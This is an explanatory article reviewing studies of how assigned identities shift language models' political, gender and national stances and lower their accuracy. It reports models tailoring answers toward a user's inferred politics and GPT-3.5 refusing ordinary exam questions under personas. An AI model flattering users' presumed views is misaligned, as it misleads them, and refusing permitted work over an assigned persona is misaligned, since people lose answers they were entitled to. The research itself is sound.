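When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was a human or a political independent, it still favored the Democratic statements, as it did by default. The shifts in the table therefore come from the partisan identities, not from merely being assigned an identity.

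### Calculating in-group and out-group bias

Let β be a model's average agreement with one side's six statements. The two biases are each a difference from the baseline:

in-group bias = β(own side's statements, with identity) − β(own side's statements, no identity)

out-group bias = β(other side's statements, with identity) − β(other side's statements, no identity)

When GPT-4o is assigned a Republican identity, its support for Republican statements rises from −1.53 to 0.90, an in-group bias of +2.43. Its support for Democratic statements falls from 2.43 to −0.54, an out-group bias of −2.97. A negative out-group bias means that the model rejects the other side's statements more than it did before it was assigned a party. When GPT-4o is assigned a Democratic identity, its support for Democratic statements rises from 2.43 to 2.84, an in-group bias of +0.41. Its support for Republican statements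 falls from −1.53 to −2.54, an out-group bias of −1.01. The paper gives this last figure as −1.02 because it subtracts before rounding.

With no assigned identity, GPT-4o rated Democratic statements 3.96 points above Republican ones. As a Democrat, it favored its own side's statements by 5.38 points, and as a Republican, by 1.44 points. Relative to the baseline, the Republican identity therefore shifted its ratings more, by 5.40 points compared with 1.42 for the Democratic identity.

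A tendency to agree with any statement can't explain these results, because the same Republican prompt raised agreement with one side's statements and lowered it with the other's. On the full Political Compass Test, that tendency can make a model appear more right-wing than it is, because the test isn't balanced between left and right, according to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026).

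The answers behind these averages varied a lot. When GPT-4o was assigned a Republican identity, its answers to the Republican statements averaged 0.90, with a standard deviation of 2.02. GPT-4o was rather inconsistent in supporting them, because with no neutral option, an average that close to zero has to come from a mixture of agreement and disagreement. The significance tests also treat the 600 answers in each average as independent, although they come from only six statements. The very small p-values (below 0.001) show that the shift on these six statements wasn't noise, but they provide little evidence about whether a different six would have shifted as much.

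### How much room there was to move

The Republican identity appears to have had by far the larger effect. Its two shifts add up to 5.40 points, compared with 1.43 for the Democratic identity. But GPT-4o's agreement with the Democratic statements was already 2.43 out of a possible 3, so no prompt could have raised it by more than 0.57.

One way to account for this is to divide each shift by the distance from the baseline to the end of the scale. The percentages in this table were calculated from the published averages and don't appear in the paper.

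| Model and identity | In-group shift | Share of available room | Out-group shift | Share of available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Republican | +2.43 of 4.53 | 54% | −2.97 of 5.43 | 55% |
| GPT-4o, Democrat | +0.41 of 0.57 | 72% | −1.02 of 1.47 | 69% |
| ChatGPT, Republican | +1.71 of 4.52 | 38% | −3.08 of 5.46 | 56% |
| ChatGPT, Democrat | +0.45 of 0.54 | 83% | −0.76 of 1.48 | 51% |
| Gemini, Republican | +1.32 of 4.79 | 28% | −2.26 of 5.19 | 44% |
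| Gemini, Democrat | +0.02 of 0.81 | 2% | −0.55 of 1.21 | 45% |
| Llama 2, Republican | +0.75 of 4.20 | 18% | −2.83 of 4.33 | 65% |
| Llama 2, Democrat | +1.00 of 1.67 | 60% | −1.20 of 1.80 | 67% |

On this measure, the order reverses for GPT-4o. The Democratic identity produced about 70 percent of its maximum possible shift, and the Republican identity about 54 percent. ChatGPT and Llama 2 show the same reversal, but Gemini doesn't.

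This doesn't prove that the Democratic identity is stronger. A shift of 72 percent of the available 0.57 points only requires some answers to change from "agree" to "strongly agree", whereas the Republican identity had to turn disagreement into agreement. Small errors can also easily distort percentages of such a small range. The Republican identity did change the models' answers more, but the experiment can't show that models take on a Republican identity more readily, because the scale left no room for the Democratic identity to produce a shift of the same size.

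The calculation also affects the paper's main claim, that out-group bias is at least as strong as in-group bias. In points, GPT-4o's out-group bias is larger under both identities, and two and a half times as large under the Democratic one. As a share of the available room on the scale, the two biases are nearly equal. So for GPT-4o, out-group bias is as strong as in-group bias, but its larger size in points seems to be a product of the scale.

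As Republicans, the three older models, by contrast, gave up Democratic views more readily than they adopted Republican ones, even after allowing for how much room each side's support had to move. Safety training may be part of the reason. Gemini consistently refused to respond to the statement "No one can feel naturally homosexual", and Llama 2 gave no usable answers to it either. As a Republican, Llama 2 also gave no usable answer to the statement about mothers and homemaking. A model that avoids endorsing statements like these can still easily reject the Democratic ones. The researchers left the missing statements out of their calculations, so the percentages for these two models are approximate.

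The size of the biases also depended on how the researchers asked for answers. When they had GPT-4o give a reason along with its opinion, its out-group bias as a Republican fell from 2.97 points to 1.86, well below its in-group bias, which stayed at 2.44. When they instead kept all the earlier questions and answers in the conversation, the in-group bias grew to 3.29 and the out-group bias to 3.70. This fits Shanahan and colleagues' account of role play, in which a model's earlier answers help determine what kind of character it is playing. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, made almost no difference.

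### Do models take on a right-wing identity more readily?

No one seems to have repeated the twelve-statement test exactly on models from 2025 or 2026. *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the study, repeats the conclusion that out-group bias is as strong as in-group bias. Different tests by other researchers help explain why the two parties' shifts were so unequal.

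Assigning GPT-4o a Democratic identity might have moved its answers only slightly to the left even on a scale with no upper limit. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its default positions are already close to those of strong Democrats on nearly every issue area, and usually more liberal.

But limited room to move further along the scale can't explain every difference between the cues. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave the full 62-statement Political Compass Test to seven open-weight models. They used 200,000 invented personas, each a short description of someone's role, background and interests, and compared the models' answers with and without an explicit political cue. A right-authoritarian cue moved every model in the intended direction and usually had the larger effect. A left-libertarian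 cue moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economic questions, opposite to the intended direction. Limited room can shrink a shift but can't reverse it, so the smaller models did respond differently to the two cues. All the models with at least 70 billion parameters moved in the intended direction under both cues.

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar asymmetry and suggested that it arises because left-libertarian writing is more common in training data. If so, a left-libertarian cue would add little to what a model already tends to write. This would explain weak shifts, but not shifts in the wrong direction.

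Models can also fail to shift when they have plenty of room to. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), larger models lean libertarian and left by default, so an authoritarian-left persona should change their social answers a lot. It moved 75 percent of economic answers in the expected direction but only 48 percent of social ones, slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance. The cause isn't known. Training data may include too few left-wing authoritarians for models to imitate one, or safety training may prevent authoritarian answers. In either case, an identity that combines views from different camps is harder to assign than one that matches a familiar type, such as an American Republican.

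A model's baseline can also shift. *Political Bias Audits* tested prompts that gave clues about the person asking without changing the model's own identity. Signs of a conservative asker moved the models' answers 0.47 to the right on the study's scale, while signs of a progressive asker moved them only 0.07 to the left. The likely reason is that a model's default answers already suit the person it infers is asking. If GPT-4o's default answers were partly adjusted to an imagined left-leaning asker, some of its apparent shift when assigned a Republican identity may come from losing that adjustment.

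### The party label and the stated belief

As the opening section described, the label "You are a Republican" worked as well alone as with the stated belief, but the belief worked poorly without the label. The same was true for Democrats. Dong and colleagues also tried longer definitions of each party, one set from a dictionary and one from research on partisan stereotypes.

| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Republican, in-group | Republican, out-group | Democrat, in-group | Democrat, out-group |
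|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and belief (main test) | +2.43 | −2.97 | +0.41 | −1.02 |
| Label only | +2.59 | −3.24 | +0.38 | −0.91 |
| Belief only | +0.47 | −0.87 | +0.05 | −0.36 |
| Label and dictionary definition | +2.84 | −3.35 | +0.50 | −1.18 |
| Label and research definition | +2.79 | −4.27 | +0.38 | −1.06 |

The small effect of the belief makes sense, because a view about public services has little to do with marijuana, adoption by same-sex couples or whether mothers should stay at home. The party label is connected to all of these issues, since the models' training data includes a great deal about Republicans' views on them.

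Adding the free-market belief to the Republican label slightly weakened the label's effect, possibly because it suggests a libertarian Republican, who might accept the Democratic statements about marijuana and civil liberties. The research definition describes a tougher Republican who wants to cut welfare benefits and promote the country's interests abroad, and it produced the largest out-group bias in the table. The label therefore accounts for most of the shift, and the rest of the prompt adjusts what sort of Republican the model plays.

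The researchers also gave GPT-4o both full identities at once, in either order. It averaged +2.03 on the Democratic statements and −1.56 on the Republican ones, which is close to its baseline, so the two contradictory identities seem to cancel out.

Other models may weigh labels and beliefs differently. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of each separately in 13 newer models, though in the main experiment the identity and opinion belonged to the user. The researchers showed each model a short news item about a policy dilemma and asked for its view. Three language models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). All 13 models shifted toward the position they associated with the user's political type, even when the user had stated no opinion.

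The models that responded most to the identity tended to respond least to a stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was among the most sensitive to identity and moved away from the opinions users expressed. Llama 3.3 70B showed the opposite pattern. The finding that a label outweighed a belief in GPT-4o therefore may not hold for every model.

As in GPT-4o, the two signals together moved the models less than the sum of their separate shifts. The combined shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still moved right by almost 7 points. The three judging models agreed less when both signals were present, so these figures are less certain than the general pattern.

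Fu and colleagues also assigned political identities to five of the models themselves. The assigned identity accounted for 21 to 25 percent of the variation in the stance scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and about 11 percent for o4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2. Most of the remaining variation came from differences between the dilemmas. This result comes closest to confirming the party effect on more recent models. The study used written responses, so the effect isn't limited to multiple-choice answers. The assigned identity hardly changed how far a user could then move the model from its new position.

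### Men and women

In the gender experiment, Dong and colleagues used prompts such as "Suppose you are a man" and ten hostile generalizations, five about each sex. One is that women are too easily offended, and another is that men who help women are often trying to prove they are better than women. A lower score is more favorable to the sex described, so a model that favors its own assigned sex has a negative in-group bias.

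| Condition (GPT-4o) | Hostile statements about men | Hostile statements about women |
|---|---|---|
| No identity | −1.06 | −2.58 |
| Man | −1.80 | −2.08 |
| Woman | −0.54 | −2.43 |

When assigned a male identity, GPT-4o became kinder to men and harsher about women. Its score for men fell from −1.06 to −1.80, an in-group bias of −0.74, and its score for women rose from −2.58 to −2.08, an out-group bias of +0.50 (lower scores are kinder). When assigned a female identity, it became harsher about men but no kinder to women, whom it already treated almost as kindly as the scale allows.

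These shifts are much smaller than those for the Republican identity, and the limits of the scale don't explain the difference. As a man, GPT-4o could have moved 5.58 points toward agreeing with hostile statements about women, but it moved only 9 percent of that distance (again calculated from the averages). As a woman, it moved 13 percent of the possible distance toward harsher answers about men. Every average in the table is below zero. Even as a man, GPT-4o's answers to the statements about women averaged about "disagree", so its out-group bias here means that it rejected sexism less strongly, not that it endorsed it.

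Of the two models for which the paper reports gender results, only GPT-4o showed out-group bias between the sexes. A man's identity made ChatGPT more favorable to men but, unlike GPT-4o, no more hostile to women. A woman's identity had little effect on ChatGPT, whose agreement with hostile statements fell by 0.14 points for those about women and 0.10 for those about men.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o prefers women to men by default, because it rejected the hostile statements about women more firmly. This conclusion is doubtful because the two sets of statements aren't equivalent. Several of the statements about men are criticisms a feminist might make, such as that men always seek more control in society than women. The statements about women are mostly complaints that women exaggerate discrimination or want special treatment. Someone who favors neither sex might well find one set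 more plausible. Comparing responses to the same set with and without an assigned identity avoids this problem.

When GPT-4o played a Republican, the difference between its answers about men and about women shrank from 1.52 points to 0.93, and according to the paper's appendix, its direction also reversed. A Democratic identity had a negligible effect. The Republican prompt doesn't mention men or women, and neither sex is the in-group of a Republican, so this shift can't be in-group favoritism in the ordinary sense. The simplest explanation is that the model has learned which opinions about the sexes usually go with being a Republican, which makes it more likely that the political shifts are also largely imitation.

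Based on these results, Dong and colleagues suggest that assigning a model the identity it favors less could offset its default lean. An earlier study of culture, *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024), found a similar shift against out-group values when ChatGPT was given an individualistic or a collectivistic persona.

### Rejecting a view and disliking the people who hold it

In the political experiment, out-group bias means disagreement with the other party's values. But none of the twelve statements mentions Democrats or Republicans, and someone can oppose legal marijuana without thinking badly of the people who support it. The gender statements come closer to measuring hostility because they are about men and women themselves, and the effects there were smaller and less consistent.

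People can strongly dislike the other party even when they disagree with it only slightly. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) measured both disagreement and dislike in 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans in the United States. Their environmental attitudes were fairly close, averaging 4.15 for Democrats and 3.73 for Republicans on a five-point scale. But their average warmth toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 22.6 for Democrats and 35.9 for Republicans. Democrats thought Republicans cared far less about the environment than they really did, guessing 2.16, which could explain some of the coldness. Republicans were still fairly cold even though their guess for Democrats, 3.96, was nearly right. A model could in principle show the opposite pattern, rejecting most of a party's positions while treating its supporters well.

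Dong and colleagues also added party names to the statements, for example "A republican believes that no one can feel naturally homosexual", and found both biases again. But these statements don't measure dislike either, and the answers are harder to interpret, because an answer of "agree" might only describe what Republicans believe.

A better test would vary a person's party separately from their opinions. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) did this with human participants. GPT-4.1 played a discussion partner from the participant's own party or the other one, and whether the partner agreed with the participant was set independently. The same design could test a model with an assigned party. If GPT-4o as a Republican were colder to a Democrat who agreed with it than to a Republican who said the same thing, that would be hostility to the group rather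 than to its views.

Some evidence suggests that an assigned party changes how a model evaluates the parties themselves. As the previous section described, Prama and colleagues found that both political identities made sentences about "they" more hostile. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) looked inside eight open models. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a direction in space. They built a "good–bad" direction by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposite words, and did the same for "liberal–conservative", "us–them" and 30 other contrasts. They then measured how closely the directions lined up, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite.

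In Llama 3.1 8B with no assigned identity, "liberal" was practically unrelated to "good" and "us", with cosines between −0.03 and 0.10. When prompted to respond as a liberal Democrat, the model associated "liberal" with "good" (0.39) and "us" (0.52). When prompted to respond as a conservative Republican, it associated "conservative" with them instead (0.47 and 0.48). Of the 33 directions, the political one changed most in its relations to the others. The differences between the two personas were similar across all eight models. They also resembled the differences between simpler language models that the researchers trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

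Llama 3.1 started close to zero on this measure, so both identities had room to move it, and they moved it by similar amounts in opposite directions. This supports the view that much of the difference between the parties in the twelve-statement test came from the limits of the scale and GPT-4o's Democratic starting point. However, these results can't separate favoritism from hostility, because "liberal" and "conservative" are opposite ends of one direction, and moving "conservative" toward "good" also moves "liberal" toward "bad".

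*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) does separate views of the opposing party from views of one's own, and uses newer models. It compares the responses of simulated partisans given briefing material with those of real people. Each simulated partisan responded to statements about both parties' supporters, such as "Democrats just don't know enough". Compared with the human pattern, GPT-5.1 went in the wrong direction on the opposing party (+0.24) and too far in the right direction on its own (−1.09). Gemini was close to the human result on the opposing party (−0.34) but went in the wrong direction on its own (+0.42). The paper interprets this as two stereotypes of a partisan, one hostile to the other side in GPT-5.1 and one loyal to their own side in Gemini. If so, the same party label can produce mainly hostility in one model and mainly favoritism in another.

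## National and cultural identities

A party label indicates which side of a familiar argument a model should take. Cultures don't form such clear opposing pairs, and a prompt about a culture is often written in its language, which may also change the answers. In the 2024 preprint of *I Am Not Them*, Dong and colleagues tested in six languages whether a model that adopts one culture's values also turns against another's, then applied the method to American politics.

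### Individualist and collectivist personas

Individualism puts personal independence and rights first, and collectivism puts the group's harmony and welfare first. The three older models from the political experiment (ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2) rated eight individualist statements, such as "One should live one's life independently of others", and nine collectivist ones, again 100 times each. The scale ran from 1 (definitely no) to 9 (definitely yes).

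The persona prompt told the model that it was "a person attributing extremely more importance to Individualism", or to collectivism, and added a short definition. Dong and colleagues used the individualist persona only in English, French and German, and the collectivist one only in Chinese, Korean and Japanese. ChatGPT's average agreement changed as follows:

| Language | Persona | Individualist statements | Collectivist statements |
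|---|---|---|---|
| English | Individualist | 7.00 → 8.49 | 7.37 → 3.41 |
| French | Individualist | 6.67 → 8.75 | 7.08 → 1.39 |
| German | Individualist | 7.75 → 8.73 | 7.54 → 3.34 |
| Chinese | Collectivist | 7.66 → 4.15 | 7.54 → 8.57 |
| Korean | Collectivist | 7.46 → 4.14 | 8.06 → 8.49 |
| Japanese | Collectivist | 7.89 → 4.84 | 7.74 → 8.59 |

On average across the six languages, agreement with the persona's own values rose by 1.15 points and agreement with the other side's values fell by 3.96, about 3.5 times as much. The fall was 5.2 times as large as the rise for Gemini and 1.8 times as large for Llama 2.

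Much of this asymmetry comes from the scale, as it did for GPT-4o's political answers. ChatGPT already agreed with both sets of values, so a persona could raise agreement with its own side's values by at most 2.33 points but lower agreement with the other side's by more than 6. As a share of the maximum possible change, the gain is larger than the loss in four of the six languages. In Japanese, for example, the persona produced 67 percent of the possible gain and 44 percent of the possible loss. The loss remains slightly larger in French and Korean.

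The wording of the persona also matters. The phrase "extremely more importance" makes a comparison that comes close to telling the model to rate the other values low, which "You are a Republican" doesn't do. When the researchers removed the words "Individualism" and "Collectivism" and kept only the descriptions, ChatGPT's shifts shrank to 0.64 and 2.52 points. Neither persona mentions a country or a people, so the experiment shows rejection of values rather than hostility to foreigners.

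The answers without a persona give some idea of the effect of language alone. Agreement with individualist statements averaged 7.14 in the three Western languages and 7.67 in the three East Asian ones, while agreement with collectivist statements averaged 7.33 and 7.78. ChatGPT therefore agreed slightly more with both kinds of statement in the East Asian languages and didn't become more collectivist in particular. With a persona, it rejected the other side's values more strongly in the Western languages (by 4.62 points, against 3.29 in the East Asian ones). But the personas differed as well as the languages, so this design can't show whether a collectivist persona would have worked equally well in English.

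### How an assigned nationality changes a model's view of other countries

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, used English prompts to assign 193 nationalities to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 27B. They asked each persona, also in English, which nation it associated with each of 516 adjectives, such as "peaceful" or "greedy and prodigal". For comparison, they gave the same models the identity of "a person".

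The researchers measured how often each country was mentioned and the share of those mentions in which the adjective was positive. They balanced the positive and negative adjectives, so a positive share of 50 percent is neutral. Assigning a nationality increased mentions of that country by an average of 16.3 percent and of its region by 33.5 percent (both apparently percentage points).

Personas from Latin America and the Caribbean named the United States in about a third of their answers, but they tended to name it for negative adjectives. In four closer case studies, the American, Russian, Indian and Chinese personas each associated their own country mainly with positive adjectives. The American persona was harshest on Russia, the Russian one on Ukraine and the Indian one on Pakistan. The personas didn't favor their whole region. The American persona was positive about Canada and Germany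 but negative about France, Italy and Australia, which the United Nations puts in the same regional group as the United States.

The models still generally favored the West when assigned a nationality. Across all the assigned nationalities, the adjectives were positive in 53 to 63 percent of the answers that named a Western country, depending on the model, but in only 30 to 44 percent of those that named an Eastern European one. GPT-4o's ratings look more positive than they should because it refused to answer 6.6 percent of the time, and nearly all of those refusals involved negative adjectives.

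Asking for an opinion directly gave very different results from the adjective test. When Kamruzzaman and Kim asked whether the persona's view of the United States was favorable, the Canadian persona said yes 99.9 percent of the time, averaged over the four models, but only 31.9 percent of its mentions of the United States in the adjective test were positive. The American persona was always favorable to Mexico when asked directly, but only 6 percent of its adjectives for Mexico were positive. A favorable answer to a direct question may therefore hide much less favorable associations.

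### Taking sides in historical disputes

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested whether models favor one country over another in historical disputes. They collected 109 events, each involving two of the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. For each event, they wrote a neutral description and an account from each country's viewpoint. The model could choose either account, call both correct or call both misleading. The researchers then repeated the test, telling the model "You are a Chinese patriot" and asking it to answer from the Chinese perspective.

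| Model (developer's country) | Chose China over the US, no identity | Chose China over the US, Chinese patriot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 19.0% | 95.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 23.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 21.4% | 92.9% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 14.3% | 100% |

The shifts are very large, but the prompt asked for the Chinese perspective, so the table mostly shows that the models can recognize that perspective and follow instructions.

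The disputes that didn't involve China are more informative, because the prompt didn't specify which side to support. In the 25 disputes between the Soviet Union and the United States, GPT-4o-mini chose the Soviet account 48 percent of the time as a Chinese patriot, up from 16 percent. GigaChat didn't change in these disputes. In the disputes between Britain and the Soviet Union, of which there were only 11, all four models moved toward the Soviet side, with Qwen rising from 9 to 55 percent. Most of the models seem to have inferred which side a Chinese patriot would take in disputes between other countries. When the Soviet Union's opponent was China, the same persona chose China in 79 to 97 percent of cases.

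The default preferences are less robust. GigaChat chose the American account over the Chinese one 71 percent of the time when the accounts were unlabeled, but 14 percent of the time when the prompt named each account's country. With the countries named, it called both accounts equally correct 62 percent of the time. Its preference in the unlabeled test may have come from the way the American accounts were written, and language models had drafted some of them.

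### Nationality and the language of the prompt

Territorial disputes make it possible to see how much an assigned nationality adds to the effect of language. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, asked GPT-4 which country 251 disputed territories belong to, in the languages of the countries that claim them. With no identity assigned, GPT-4 named the country actually in control 76.9 percent of the time when asked in that country's language, but only 63.2 percent of the time in a rival claimant's language. The bias score is the gap between the two as a share of the second:

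(76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2 ≈ 21.6 percent

In another condition, GPT-4 had to answer in the claimant country's language and begin with "As a citizen of" that country. The two figures became 80.6 and 60.3 percent, and the bias score rose to 33.8. The gap between the figures was 13.7 points with language alone, and the assigned nationality added 6.6 points. GPT-4 usually named the country in control even when answering as a citizen of a rival claimant, so it didn't simply give every territory to its assigned country. However, Li and colleagues always matched the nationality to the language. For instance, they never asked GPT-4 about Crimea in Ukrainian while assigning it Russian citizenship.

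In case studies of territorial disputes, the language of the question was sometimes enough to change GPT-4's answer. Without a persona, it said Crimea belonged to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. For the Golan Heights, it named Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic by default, but named Syria in Arabic when it answered as a Syrian citizen. It made the same switch when it answered as a UN peacekeeper, so the change can't be attributed to Syrian loyalty.

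Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, come closest to separating nationality from language. They gave a standard survey of cultural values to four OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and to DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1. In both English and Simplified Chinese, they assigned the models an American identity, a Chinese identity or none. They added up how far the models' scores on six cultural dimensions were from those of real American and Chinese respondents. A lower total means a closer match.

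| Prompt | Distance from China | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|
| English, no identity | 1,349.75 | 654.75 |
| English, identity of the country in the column | 947.75 | 682.25 |
| Chinese, no identity | 1,145.25 | 867.75 |
| Chinese, identity of the country in the column | 1,059 | 855 |

Assigning a Chinese identity in English brought the models 30 percent closer to Chinese values, about twice the effect of switching the language to Chinese. Doing both brought them only 22 percent closer, so switching the language weakened the identity's effect. Language mattered more than identity for the United States. An American identity in Chinese brought the models only 1.5 percent closer to American values, while switching from Chinese to English with no identity brought them 25 percent closer.

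These results are about values, not favoritism. They are also noisy, because each condition had only 20 surveys per model and the researchers set the randomness of the answers very high. The researchers had reworded the questions to ask what "the average person" feels, so a model with a Chinese identity may have been describing Chinese people.

Other evidence on language is mixed. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) found that the same model, with no assigned identity, could express different cultural values in Chinese and English. Salnikov and colleagues report that translating their prompts made only a marginal difference, but some of their figures changed more than that. GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese account over the American one in 21 percent of cases in English and 43 percent in Chinese, while Qwen's preference for the American account grew in Chinese.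 The comparison covered only 14 events, and each of these changes reflects a difference of three events.

In newer models too, the effect of language varies in direction. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests in eight languages for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. Many models refused much more often in some languages than in others, but the languages with more refusals differed from model to model, and the differences largely cancelled out on average.

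### The developer's country

A Chinese-made model might favor China without being told to. The Chinese-language sentence completions described earlier can't test this, because every model in that experiment was made in China.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven small open models from the United States, France and China. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country's actions were more justified. They gave the models no identity and swapped the countries' roles so that neither was always the aggressor. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was about neutral on China, but its chat version favored China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, further training shifted the model toward China if its developer was Chinese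 and away from China if its developer was Western.

A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. Mistral, a French model, favored France in French but disfavored it in English. The English result is shaky because the model put just 9 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers.

Larger commercial models don't consistently favor their home countries either. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than three Western models did, especially in Simplified Chinese, but it rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. Mistral rated Macron no higher than the other models did. In *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave the same policies lower scores when told that China or Russia supported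 them. DeepSeek mostly didn't unless it had to justify its scores, in which case it lowered them sharply for both countries.

Martorell and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 12 American and 12 Chinese models, though they assigned nationalities to the user and the person affected, not to the model. Both sets of models refused slightly less often when a user from China or an allied country wanted to reduce the power of someone from the United States or one of its allies than when the roles were reversed. The refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

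There is little controlled evidence on how a developer's country interacts with an assigned nationality. Luther and Brown varied nationality, language and developer together, but with only two developers. Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to American than to Chinese values in all six conditions, even when assigned a Chinese identity and prompted in Chinese. GPT-5 did not come close to Chinese values either, so DeepSeek's result can't be explained simply by where it was made. The best evidence on favoritism itself is the Chinese patriot test of Salnikov and colleagues, in which American, Chinese and Russian models all chose China over the United States at least 92.9 percent of the time. The developer's country made almost no difference when the instruction was that explicit.

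## Lower accuracy and refusals under demographic identities

Assigning an identity to a model can change which side it takes in a dispute. It can also lower the model's accuracy on questions that have the same right answer for everyone, such as chemistry problems.

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, looked for such losses with 19 personas covering race, gender, religion, disability and political affiliation. They used 24 sets of questions, 22 of them from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with subjects from abstract algebra to law. The other two covered sports and short Python programs. They tested four models, mainly the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. None of the four is current, so the figures describe how models behaved in 2023.

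A persona prompt could lower accuracy by distracting the model, whatever identity it names. To rule this out, Gupta and colleagues also assigned the model the identity of a "Human". GPT-3.5 scored about the same with this persona as with no identity, so they measured every loss against the Human persona. Each accuracy figure averages nine runs, three for each of three wordings of the instruction.

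Of the 19 personas, 80 percent lost accuracy on at least one set of questions. The physically disabled and religious personas lost more than 35 percent of their accuracy on average (a fall from 60 to 39 percent correct is a 35 percent loss). Those two personas and the atheist one did significantly worse than the "Human" persona on at least 20 of the 24 sets, while the African persona did so on only four. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant loss overall, which may hint that the model's "Human" persona resembles them.

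Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of personas directly. For each pair, the table gives the set of questions with the largest loss, so it shows extreme differences rather than typical ones.

| Personas compared | Largest loss for the second persona | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied, physically disabled | 62.5% | High school world history |
| Atheist, religious | 56.4% | College physics |
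| Jewish, Christian | 26.4% | College mathematics |
| Obama supporter, Trump supporter | 48.6% | Python programs |
| Lifelong Democrat, lifelong Republican | 16.7% | Professional law |

The results for the two political pairs differ considerably, although both pairs compare a Republican identity with a Democratic one. GPT-3.5 apparently associated supporting Donald Trump with much weaker programming than it did being a Republican.

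### One question, three outcomes

Suppose a model must answer a multiple-choice chemistry question about the change in entropy when a mole of water vaporizes at its boiling point, 373 kelvin, which takes 40,700 joules. (The question is invented, but GPT-3.5 was given one on the same subject.) Dividing the heat by the temperature gives about 109 joules per kelvin. A model that does this and picks the matching option scores a point.

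The second possibility is that the model abstains, or refuses to answer. When assigned the identity of a religious person, GPT-3.5 replied to the real question that the entropy change was "beyond the scope of my religious understanding". A reader can see from this reply that the assigned identity caused the failure.

The third possibility is a silent error. The model works through the problem but divides by 100, the boiling point in Celsius, and confidently picks 407. It doesn't mention religion, and the mistake looks like one any student could make. A single such answer can't show that the identity was responsible. The effect shows only if the model makes such mistakes more often with one identity than with another on the same questions.

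An abstention and a wrong answer both score zero, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often a persona abstained. Gupta and colleagues sorted the errors and found that abstentions made up 58 percent of them for the physically disabled persona, 49 percent for the religious one and 35 percent for the atheist one. For the racial, gender and political personas, the share was under 11 percent. Even a share that small could explain a small drop in accuracy. If a persona misses 44 questions in 100 and the Human persona misses 40, four abstentions among the 44 would account for the difference.

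To check for wrong answers given without a refusal, the researchers compared pairs of personas using only the questions the model had answered as both. The accuracy gaps narrowed for pairs with many refusals, but some large gaps remained. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter persona still scored 39 percent below the Obama supporter persona. That figure comes from one wording, one run and at most 99 questions, and the researchers picked it out of many comparisons, so its exact size is unreliable. The remaining gaps still suggest that counting only refusals would miss part of the problem.

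### A stereotype applied to the model's own group

These losses aren't in-group favoritism. A history question involves no out-group, and the answer affects only the person who asked. The results also don't favor the group whose identity the model was assigned. For example, GPT-3.5 wrote in one reply that, as a physically disabled person, it couldn't conduct legal research.

Social identity theory would predict a different reply, since it assumes that members want their group to compare well with others. A disabled person who identified with other disabled people would be unlikely to volunteer that disability prevents someone from understanding the law. The reply reads like an outsider's stereotype written in the first person. That fits the role-play account, in which a model builds a character from what people have written about a group, including outsiders who think little of it.

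GPT-3.5 rejected the same stereotype when the researchers asked directly whether a physically disabled or an able-bodied person was better at math, saying that disability had nothing to do with mathematical ability. Gupta and colleagues conclude that safety training had only a surface-level effect. A likely reason is that a direct question about a stereotype resembles the questions that developers train models to answer carefully, while an algebra problem that follows a persona instruction doesn't. The researchers did not determine whether the abstentions come from the original training text, later tuning or a filter added afterward.

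Some abstentions don't reflect a stereotype about ability. When assigned an atheist identity, GPT-3.5 declined a question about the absolute poverty line, giving as its reason that it didn't believe in one drawn by a "higher power or divine authority". The model seems to have applied the identity to a question where it was irrelevant, and it's hard to see what prejudice about atheists this would express. Since the atheist persona lost accuracy on most of the 24 sets, this kind of misapplication may explain a fair part of the results.

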